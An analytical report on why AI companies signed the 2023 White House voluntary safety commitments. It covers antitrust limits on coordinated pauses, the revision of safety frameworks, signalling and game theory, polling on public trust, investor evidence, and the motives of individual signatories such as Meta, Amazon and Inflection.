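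The wish to avoid a race on safety better explains why some companies asked for laws than why seven signed the pledges. A law could have applied to every developer selling in the United States and punished those that broke it.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Competitors who agree to restrain themselves may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

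In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applied these rules to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their proposal, if a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it and other developers would pause work on similar models. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | How it would work | Antitrust risk in Felstead's view |
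|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with each other | Considerable, because a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer makes its own contract with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failed test | Some, though a court might be readier to weigh the benefits |
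| Legal requirement | The law orders developers to pause | None |

A private contract to pause would do more than a voluntary pause to solve a prisoner's dilemma, but it carries the most legal risk. A law would bind everyone without that risk, so a company that wants its rivals to be careful has another reason to ask for one.

OpenAI's charter could have run into the same difficulty. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But the company had also promised to assist the other project, which would presumably have to consent, and a court might see the result as an agreement between competitors to limit output.

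The July 2023 commitments probably carried little antitrust risk, because the companies promised to test and report on their models but didn't agree to hold any back. Antitrust law may help explain why they didn't promise more. Anthropic asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination the law allows, in a submission to the US Commerce Department that Felstead quotes. He points out that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies from coordinating even if their fears are unfounded. The legal risk can also be an excuse for a company that doesn't want to slow down.

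The law has since become less clear. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They did not ask for comments on possible new ones until February 2026 (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still unsure what they could lawfully share through the Frontier Model Forum. Two months later, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated and verified pause, which Anthropic had recently raised as a possibility.

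### Safety frameworks spread

Anthropic's hope that rivals would copy its policy partly came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced such a framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). More than half of these frameworks had appeared that year.

Companies had reasons besides imitation to publish such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would do so. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require something similar of frontier developers, though Anthropic's policy and others like it helped inform those rules.

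The frameworks also vary a good deal, so two companies can both have one without being equally careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies differ in how they define dangerous levels of capability, how often they test for them and what they promise to do about them. For example, some companies promise only to pause development, while others might delete a model's weights.

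### What if a rival is less careful?

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* under which it may relax its safeguards against a particular danger if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

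OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the careless rival's. But the least careful developer would then determine how far OpenAI could relax them, and that developer might never have promised anything. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a new competitor's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would decide whether that condition was met.

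Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

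Anthropic could be right about this, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument to keep going. Anthropic also had reasons for the change besides competition. It had found it hard to tell whether its models had reached the capability levels in its own policy, and it cited a RAND report which concluded that no company could yet secure its models against the most capable state hackers.

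The July 2026 version of the policy includes new promises that depend on competitors.

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
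- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions apply. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Some observers saw the 2026 revision as a broken promise. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought the policy was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In a comment on the same post on the forum LessWrong, a critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.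 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some outsiders now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. If rivals reached the same conclusion, the revision made future promises less useful for coordination.

OpenAI has also dropped its most demanding promise about competition. Its April 2026 principles no longer include the charter's commitment to step aside for a safer project, according to Euronews (2026).

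### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

The companies' policies describe an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. Anthropic promises to be careful if its competitors can be shown to be careful too, and OpenAI reserves the right to relax its precautions, but only after a rival has been careless. The most successful developers in Han and colleagues' model followed a similar rule, although they could also see and punish cheating.

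The companies' conduct is harder to interpret. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost, and some rivals adopted similar filters. In a prisoner's dilemma, those rivals should have taken advantage of Anthropic's caution by leaving the filters out. But the filters may have been so little of a burden that each company would have used them whatever the others did, in which case the companies were not in a prisoner's dilemma.

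An expensive precaution, such as a long pause, would make it easier to tell which of the two games the companies are in. In an assurance game, a company would pause if it knew that all its rivals would, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep working to overtake them. No company has faced that choice, because none has had proof that all its rivals were being careful. Without such proof, companies in an assurance game may hurry as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

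The record so far looks most like an assurance game in which the companies don't trust each other enough to be careful when caution would set them back. This reading relies heavily on the companies' own accounts of themselves, and OpenAI's decision to drop its promise to step aside counts somewhat against it. If the reading is right, reliable ways to check on rivals could slow a safety race considerably even without large penalties, but the July 2023 commitments included neither reliable checks nor large penalties.

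## What did the companies gain in reputation, customers and investment?

A company can benefit from a pledge that nobody checks if it impresses people who don't look closely. In July 2023 those people could have included the public, business customers, government buyers, investors and potential employees, and the companies plausibly hoped to win their trust. But no known study measures how signing affected sales, share prices or recruitment, and the opinion polls are too inconsistent to show an effect on trust.

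### What can a pledge tell an outsider?

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a costly act reveals a hidden quality. In its example, employers can't tell which job applicants will produce 1 and which will produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones ½, and it doesn't make anyone better at the job. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

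- A less productive applicant ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, so they don't study.
- A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying and 1 by not studying, so they study.

Employers can use education to tell who is productive. If education were equally hard for everyone, all the applicants would get the same amount of it and employers would learn nothing from it.

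A safety pledge could signal how careful a company is, which outsiders can't see directly. A promise to test models should create less extra work for a careful company, because it runs the tests anyway. But a careless company has to do the extra work only if it is held to the promise. Nobody had the job of checking the July 2023 commitments, so signing them created about the same amount of work for careful and careless companies. All seven companies signed the same terms, so outsiders couldn't tell from the signatures which was the most careful. Wang and colleagues later gave the seven very different scores for keeping their promises.

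*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applied similar ideas to AI developers two months before the signing. Some signals are easy to fake, like the bright colours of poisonous frogs, which harmless frogs can copy. Rosenstock argues that even an executive's honest statement of intentions can be useless for predicting what the company will do. Rosenstock also warns that developers might "launder" signals through governments or universities, which make a commercial message look disinterested. A promise made beside the president could look more disinterested for the same reason, even if nobody planned it.

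CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four ways a signal can be costly to its sender. The table pairs each with its closest counterpart in the July 2023 commitments.

| Type of cost | When the company pays | Closest example in the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | The signing itself |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Secure storage for model weights |
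| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Red-teaming of each major new model |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it can recover some of the money | Research on how models reach their decisions |

On signing day the companies had only made promises, and a promise is only as strong a signal as the penalty for breaking it. The effort and expense of keeping those promises would be better evidence of care, but a company takes them on only when it does the work.

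A common pledge is most useful to the least careful company that signs, because people who can't tell the signatories apart will think equally well of all of them. Careful companies can benefit too. In Spence's example, if half the applicants are more productive than the rest and nobody studies, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. The more productive applicants are better off than when they had to study to set themselves apart, which left them with only 1.25. In the same way, a careful company might prefer an easy pledge that everyone signs to a demanding one that proves it is the most careful.

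### Protection from a rival's accident

Signing could also have made the seven companies look better than those that hadn't signed. The Center for AI Safety commended the seven that day in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. The distinction soon meant less, because eight more companies signed in September.

A shared reputation also exposes each company to the others' mistakes. According to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, share prices of chemical companies with related operations fell in the days after each accident, whoever was at fault. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm to other firms increased after a major crisis and decreased once the industry began regulating itself through Responsible Care.

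In an earlier study, King and Lenox had found that members of Responsible Care cleaned up no faster than other companies. Together, the two studies suggest that a voluntary programme can protect an industry's reputation without improving its members' conduct, although investors may just have become less nervous as the crisis receded. AI companies would have had the same reason to act together if the public saw them as one industry. There seems to be no similar study of whether an incident at one AI company hurts the others, or whether the pledges changed this.

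### Did the public trust the companies more?

The White House put four of the eight commitments under the heading "Trust". In a poll on 24 July, three days after the signing, 77% of Americans supported commitments to internal and external security testing, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023). But only 32% had heard about the White House agreement, and 71% wanted Congress to turn the pledges into legal requirements.

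In the same poll, 48% trusted technology companies to uphold their commitment to developing AI responsibly. Five weeks before the signing, only 15% had trusted the companies developing AI to do so responsibly, according to Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023). The 33-point difference isn't a reliable measure of a gain in trust, because the two polls asked different questions and only the June poll used a random sample. The pledges are also unlikely to have caused so large a change, since trust would have risen by 32 points even if everyone who had heard the news had switched from distrust to trust. Some respondents may have learned about the pledges from the poll itself, but that wouldn't have changed opinion in the rest of the country.

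Other surveys covered longer periods, and they point in different directions.

- In July 2023, 39% of American adults believed that AI was safe and secure, nine points fewer than in November 2022, according to MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023).
- American trust in AI companies fell from 50% to 35% over five years, according to figures from the public relations firm Edelman in Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024).
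- Gallup (2025) found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, up ten points since 2023. The share slipped to 27% the following year, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

Only Gallup's figures rose after 2023, and they concern businesses that use AI, most of which had nothing to do with the pledges.

### Does a reputation for safety win customers?

According to the White House text of the commitments, the signatories understood that red-teaming was "essential for building successful products" and for public confidence in AI. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website, for example, has reason to care whether the chatbot insults people or leaks their data. But there is no known survey of whether business customers considered the pledges when choosing a supplier. Most of the leading American suppliers had signed, so the pledges would have given a buyer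 little help in choosing between them.

The best evidence on government buyers concerns a later voluntary agreement. In August 2024 Anthropic agreed to let a federal testing body, now called CAISI, examine its models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. In answers to a House committee, Anthropic (2025) said this had been key to the government's understanding of what AI models can do in national security, and also cited its models for national security customers. The answers don't show that the testing won Anthropic any contracts, though officials who have tested a company's models may well be more comfortable buying them.

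There is more evidence about consumers. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compares trust with use, based on surveys by the polling company Morning Consult. The share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) peaked in October 2025 and then fell, while use kept rising. People will evidently use chatbots from companies they have doubts about, though use might have grown faster if they had trusted the companies more. Trust can also result from use. In Ipsos' July 2023 poll, 67% of recent AI users trusted the companies, compared with 48% of all adults.

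Anthropic has done more than its rivals to present itself as the safe choice, but 73% of American adults had no opinion of it in the spring of 2026. Laughlin's figures imply that about 65% of those with an opinion trusted Anthropic, compared with 58% for OpenAI and 72% for Gemini, which is made by the much more familiar Google. Only 13% of Americans thought AI companies in general were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do.

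Signing the July 2023 commitments had given companies no obvious advantage in trust by April 2026. Over the previous year, net trust fell by 5.5 points for xAI and 5.4 for Perplexity, neither of which had signed, and by 5 points for Meta AI, whose owner had signed.

A visible sacrifice may impress consumers more than a promise does. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in 2026, in the days after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. The dispute also brought Anthropic a lot of publicity, so some people may have downloaded the app out of curiosity. Downloads bring in little money unless people keep using the app and pay for it, and the refusal put Anthropic in conflict with a very large potential customer.

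### Investors and recruits

Nobody appears to have published a study of how share prices reacted to the signing. Such a study would be difficult because only Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company had publicly traded shares, and investors had known since June that pledges were coming, so prices could have moved well before 21 July.

The closest evidence comes from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), which used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to measure daily news about several kinds of AI risk. It then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each measure. One measure peaked during major AI policy news, such as news of the EU's AI Act or technology firms' voluntary safety commitments. The shares that moved most closely with this measure later earned about half a percentage point more per month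 than those that moved least with it, after adjustment for other common influences on returns.

Shen's explanation is that such shares do well when AI policy becomes clearer, and that investors want a higher return for the risk that it becomes less clear. If this is right, investors care about AI policy. But the result covers thousands of companies and many kinds of news, and Shen found the same pattern in the period before ChatGPT existed, so the result doesn't show that investors rewarded any company for signing a pledge.

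Investors seem to reward good conduct in other fields. Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, found that American companies' share prices rose on news that they had behaved responsibly towards the environment and fell on news that they hadn't. However, the July 2023 commitments largely matched what the companies were already doing, so investors learned little new about their conduct.

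The younger companies depended more on investors' goodwill, but they already had plenty of it before the signing. Inflection and Anthropic had raised more than $1.7 billion in the preceding months, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023). Amazon agreed to invest in Anthropic two months after the signing, but there is no known link between that decision and the pledges.

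A reputation for safety could also help a company hire researchers who worry about AI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, for example, has recommended Anthropic to talented engineers. No known survey or hiring record shows whether the pledges influenced anyone's choice of employer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all made the same promises, so the pledges alone would have given a researcher little reason to choose one over another.

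### A place beside the president

The signing gave the companies access as well as publicity. Biden stood among the seven companies' leaders, spoke for six minutes, and called the group "critical in shepherding that innovation with responsibility and safety", according to the White House transcript. The leaders then went to another meeting, which Biden said he would join later.

Such meetings help a company learn what officials are planning and object before they settle on a text. The White House was preparing its executive order on AI at the time. What the companies asked for that day isn't public. Microsoft and Google hardly needed a pledge to get access to officials in Washington, and they had already met Biden in May. Inflection gained more, since it appeared as an equal of companies many times its size. The invitation may have impressed outsiders more than the signature, because any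 company could have made the same promises without being chosen by the White House.

### Were the warnings a form of advertising?

Some critics thought the companies' talk of danger was itself good for business. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist for the Los Angeles Times, argued in March 2023 that the start-ups selling AI wanted people to be afraid of it. Andrew Ng instead accused companies of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt their competitors.

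Such warnings would work as advertising by implying that a company's models are powerful. If a developer warns that its models may soon help someone design a biological weapon, a customer may conclude that the models can easily handle a contract or a spreadsheet. An investor may conclude that the company is close to building a very valuable product. The warning is easy to make, so a company with a mediocre model could make it too. Customers can test the product before relying on it, but investors can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Warnings about future systems should therefore be more useful for raising money than for selling subscriptions.

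The theory that the warnings were marketing is hard to test because a sincere warning and a promotional one can use the same words. Sales figures don't help much, since ChatGPT was already a huge success when Altman signed the extinction statement. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a commentary very critical of the company, declines to argue that the warnings are marketing because a timeline can't show what people intended. A marketing plan or investor presentation that recommended talking about danger would be much better evidence, but none is publicly known. OpenAI's 2018 charter counts somewhat against the theory, because OpenAI was already worried about a careless race when it had no chatbot to sell, although it did need money and researchers.

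Warnings of catastrophe also have drawbacks that ordinary advertising doesn't. YouGov polled American voters during the week of the signing, and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% wanted to slow down the development of AI, while 8% wanted to speed it up. It also reported that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% opposed one. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. The institute campaigns for AI policies, so its choice of questions may have encouraged worried answers. But Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* also found that AI products made two in three Americans nervous.

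Others were also frightening the public, and these polls don't show how much the companies' warnings contributed. Still, an executive who used danger to sell AI would also have given voters a reason to support restrictions on it. The open letter had already called for developers to pause the training of more powerful models, which was the work investors were paying for.

A company can demonstrate caution and advertise its product with the same decision. In April 2026, Anthropic published a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding ways to attack computer systems. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it gave access only to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare. A careless company would be less willing to give up the sales from a public release,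 so the decision is better evidence of caution than signing the White House commitments. By announcing it, Anthropic also advertised the model's power to potential customers. The net cost depends on how much Anthropic would have earned from a public release and how much of that it recovered through publicity and later sales.

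## Why did Meta, Amazon, Inflection and the later signatories join?

Only four of the 16 companies that made the commitments founded the Frontier Model Forum. The other twelve included a social media company that gave its models away, a start-up with 40 employees, a chip maker and a military contractor. Meta and Inflection explained why they signed. For most of the others, the best available evidence is the business they were in, which can only suggest a motive.

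### Meta promises security and publishes its weights

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, three days before the signing. Meta (2023) announced that the release included the weights and was free for research and commercial use. Microsoft, Meta's preferred partner, and Amazon both offered the model on their cloud services. Three of the seven companies were therefore distributing an open-weight model in the same week they promised to protect model weights.

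Companies could sign and still publish model weights because the commitment covered only *unreleased* weights. In the White House text, they agreed to store such weights in a way that reduced the risk of "unsanctioned release". Meta would have to protect a new frontier model from theft during development, but once it chose to publish the weights, the release was sanctioned and the duty ended. The commitment set no conditions on that choice. The White House announcement of the September signatories described an agreement to release weights only when intended "and when security risks are considered", but the commitment itself doesn't include the condition about security risks.

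The commitment's wording suits a full release better than a cautious one. Meta had given the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, and someone leaked it. If those weights still counted as unreleased, the leak was what the companies later promised to guard against, whereas publishing the weights for everyone would have been consistent with that promise.

The model-specific commitments did not cover Llama 2, because it was already public and less capable than GPT-4. Meta had also done much of what the commitments required. Its staff and outside testers had red-teamed the versions tuned for chat, and it had published a paper describing the model's shortcomings.

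LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September that Meta had joined because the commitments reflected a consensus about "things that we have been building into our products for years". A White House official had earlier told reporters that the pledges would change the status quo for some companies, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, but LeCun's testimony suggests he didn't think Meta was one of them.

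Meta may also have hoped that the pledges would encourage other governments to choose something milder than the AI Act, which the EU was then negotiating. LeCun wrote in his testimony that American-led frameworks could offer "alternatives to approaches that are designed to curtail American innovation". He named no country and may not have had that law in mind, but Clegg's signing-day description of the commitments as a model for other governments fits this reading.

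### Clegg and LeCun on open models

Two days before the signing, Clegg told BBC radio that many warnings about existential danger concerned models that didn't exist yet. He called the models Meta was publishing "quite stupid" in many ways, according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023). The computer scientist Wendy Hall had likened their release to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb, which Clegg dismissed as hyperbole. He said 350 people had spent several months stress-testing Meta's models.

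Clegg left room for stricter treatment of future models. He wrote in the Financial Times that much more powerful AI "may necessitate a different response" if it became plausible, according to National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*. Altman took a similar position in the Senate, where he wanted licences for future models but not for existing ones. Clegg was less worried, though. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reported in November that he had compared the public's fears to past panics over video games and bicycles and warned against regulating too early.

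LeCun objected most to rules on research. In October he called regulating AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He could still support the pledges because they required red-teaming for major public releases but did not limit what a company could train. The licensing Altman proposed would have covered development as well as release.

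At the September hearing, the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, asked LeCun how Meta could democratise access to AI and still have guardrails. Warner said that social media companies had once promised to work out the guardrails later, and he didn't think they ever had. LeCun replied that the models released so far were basic infrastructure, of little use until someone adapted them to a particular purpose, and that open software had won on the internet because it was safer and easier to customise. His answer didn't include any guardrail that would still work after a release (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2023). Another witness, Jeffrey Ding, was less convinced that openness was the best way to reduce harm from powerful models. He pointed out that OpenAI could set rules for ChatGPT's use because it controlled access to the model.

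Meta earned its money from advertising and lost few sales by giving a model away, which probably made openness easier to support. LeCun told the senators that an open model could become an industry standard. At OpenAI, by contrast, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever acknowledged "near-term and commercial incentives against open source" (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*). He also worried that a far more capable model would be too dangerous to publish.

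Meta may have had more to lose than the others by refusing to sign. Two senators had written to Zuckerberg in June about the LLaMA leak, and Meta was the only one of the seven known for publishing its most capable language models. By signing, it joined its rivals in a White House agreement that did not restrict open releases. This explanation is an inference, since neither Clegg nor LeCun gave it as a reason.

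### Amazon: a pledge that left out most of its AI business

No Amazon executive seems to have explained the company's decision in as much detail as LeCun explained Meta's. In 2023 Amazon rented computing power to AI developers and was starting to sell access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. Its own Titan models were much less prominent, and in July only selected customers could use them.

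The commitments apply to companies that develop and release models. They impose no duties on a company for renting out chips or hosting another developer's model, so they did not affect most of Amazon's AI business. Microsoft's proposals for licensed data centres and customer checks would have affected that business directly. President Biden's executive order in October also affected it directly, by starting work on rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models.

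Amazon could also have gained a little prestige. The White House text lists Titan beside GPT-4 and Claude 2 as an example of the industry frontier, which overstated Titan's standing. Amazon also sells access to many developers' models, so it benefits if customers feel safe using any of them. Both are plausible reasons to sign, but there is no direct evidence for either.

On 25 September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to make Amazon its main cloud provider. Anthropic wanted compulsory safety tests, while Meta, whose Llama 2 model Amazon was still distributing, warned against early regulation. Amazon could make money from both companies, so it had a commercial reason to prefer a pledge that didn't take sides between them.

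### Inflection: a seat at the table

On 29 June 2023, about three weeks before the signing, Inflection AI (2023) announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates. The company had 40 employees and had now raised $1.525 billion in total. It was building a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Its first model was said to be comparable to GPT-3.5, the generation before GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Inflection raises $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, and others for generative AI* (2023).

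Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive and a co-founder of DeepMind, gave his reasons in a September interview with 80,000 Hours. Asked whether Inflection was speeding up a race that his own book warned about, he answered that other companies would build powerful models whatever Inflection did. He said that being "at the table" let Inflection shape what happened and put safety and ethics at the forefront of discussions, and he gave the White House signing as an example. He also said that Inflection was advocating regulation, because governments would have to deal with most of the threats he had described.

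A company that only wanted status could give the same explanation, but Suleyman also said things that were awkward for him. He thought publishing the weights of every future frontier model would spread dangerous power too widely, and admitted that this view was "a bit of a total conflict of interest" for someone who had raised so much money to build closed models. But he thought Llama 2, Meta's model at the time, had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and that it was good to have such models available.

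Signing required little of Inflection at first, because its model was well below the frontier. But Suleyman expected to train models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months, and the commitments would probably have covered them. A full testing programme would have occupied a much larger share of Inflection's staff than of Google's. Suleyman may have expected some of the tests to be easy, since he said Inflection was not working on autonomy or on models that improve themselves.

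Inflection lost its place among the leading developers in March 2024, when Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for the right to use its models. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products, and Inflection continued under new management as a supplier of AI to businesses. Inflection's low score for keeping the commitments is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues counted evidence published up to the end of 2024, nine months after most of the staff had left.

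### A revised text for September

CNAS (2023) noted that the July group included most of the companies with the expertise and computing power to build frontier models. Most of the eight companies that signed in September were well behind them. Under the July text, these later signers might never have released a model that the testing and reporting commitments covered.

The September version instead covered any generative model more powerful than the company's own best one. Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some test, a company's best scores 40, and that company's next model scores 50. The September text covers the new model, but the July text doesn't. The September threshold had no clear meaning for a company that had never made a generative model, because it had no earlier model to compare with its first.

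The revised White House text also gave companies more flexibility in other ways. It recognises that a company's responsibilities depend on its role in developing AI, and it makes red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". The reference to contracts could matter to a company that works inside its customers' systems, if a contract forbids it from disclosing flaws it finds there to anyone else.

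It isn't publicly known whether the companies asked for these changes or officials offered them. If the companies asked, they took the wording seriously, perhaps because their lawyers were thinking about the FTC.

### The eight September companies

The table compares the text with each company's business. The last column is an interpretation and does not report what the companies said.

| Company | Main AI business in 2023 | How the commitments fitted |
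|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for training and running models | No duty concerned selling chips |
| Palantir | Data analysis for armies, intelligence agencies and companies | Had few models of its own to test or protect |
| Scale AI | Training data and model testing, including for the US military | Sold the kind of testing that signatories promised |
| IBM | AI tools for businesses | New wording on roles and uses matched its policy |
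| Salesforce | Customer-management software | Mostly produced text, which needed no marking |
| Adobe | Image software and the image generator Firefly | Already labelled Firefly's images |
| Cohere | Language models for businesses | Its next flagship model would be covered |
| Stability AI | Open-weight image generators | Could keep publishing weights, but marks were easy to remove |

Nvidia sold chips to many of the other signatories, so it had an interest in public acceptance of AI. It also depended on the Commerce Department, which decides what advanced chips American companies may sell to China. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, helped bring the eight companies together at the White House. Nvidia had a reason to stay on good terms with her department, though no public evidence shows that this influenced its decision to join.

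Palantir and Scale AI had a similar reason to join, because the federal government was an important customer. The White House announced in the same statement that it would soon publish draft guidance on how agencies buy and use AI. A contractor hoping to sell AI to those agencies probably would not have wanted to refuse the White House at that point. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the commitments suit such companies badly. For example, a company that largely doesn't develop models promised to secure model weights. A company that signed a promise with so little bearing on its work may have cared more about its relationship with the government than about what it was promising.

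Adobe, IBM and Salesforce sold software to businesses and belonged to BSA, a trade group that also included Microsoft. On the day of the July signing, BSA welcomed the administration's efforts to set rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023). Their trade group therefore already supported the government's approach. Once Microsoft had signed, they may also have wanted to give cautious customers the same assurance. Cohere, which competed with OpenAI for business customers, may have reasoned the same way.

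The promise to mark AI-generated images affected the image-generator developers Adobe and Stability AI differently. Adobe had founded a group in 2019 to develop labels showing where an image came from, so it could present the pledge as support for its own work. Stability AI published the weights of its Stable Diffusion models, and anyone who downloaded one could remove the code that added a mark. Publishing weights also gave it the same reason as Meta to accept a promise that covered only unreleased ones. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images were suing Stability AI over its training data, a subject the pledges left out.

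### Why would IBM sign if it opposed licensing?

IBM had told the Senate that it wanted rules for particular uses of AI and didn't think the country needed a new agency. The commitments were compatible with this position because they created no licence or regulator. The September text came closer to IBM's view by taking a model's use into account.

IBM remained free to oppose the companies that wanted licences after signing, and it soon did so openly. In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development of AI. Its members included Intel, AMD, Dell, Sony and several universities. Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs team, told O'Brien that raising fears about open-source innovation was a "classic regulatory capture approach", and that Microsoft had done the same for decades to protect Windows and Office. IBM had supported Linux, a free rival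 to Windows, since the 1990s, so its preference for open software and its quarrel with Microsoft long predated the pledges.

By the end of 2023, four signatories that sold closed models belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and a few others, including IBM and Meta, belonged to the AI Alliance. Many signatories, such as Amazon and Nvidia, belonged to neither. A company could join either group without breaking its commitments.

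### Apple and the companies that stayed out

Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group. Wang and colleagues note that it signed after launching Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers. Little is known about Apple's public reasons. It may have waited because it had no generative AI product in 2023 that seemed to call for a pledge. By 2024 it had one, and its main American competitors had already signed.

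Timing may also explain why xAI and Mistral didn't sign. Elon Musk announced xAI nine days before the July signing, and the company released its first model in November. Mistral, a French company, released its first model two weeks after the September signing. Unlike Apple, neither joined later, but both made similar promises to governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, so they probably didn't object to voluntary commitments in principle. The Chinese developer Zhipu also made the Seoul promises but not the White House ones. Midjourney, which made a popular image generator, and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, never signed the White House commitments either. None of these companies is known to have explained why it didn't sign, and the White House may not have asked them to.

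### The cost of saying no

The signatories disagreed about what governments should do. Microsoft wanted a licensing agency and IBM didn't. Suleyman wanted limits on publishing the weights of future models, while Meta wanted to keep publishing its own. They could all sign because the commitments didn't settle these disputes, so no single policy aim can explain why every company joined.

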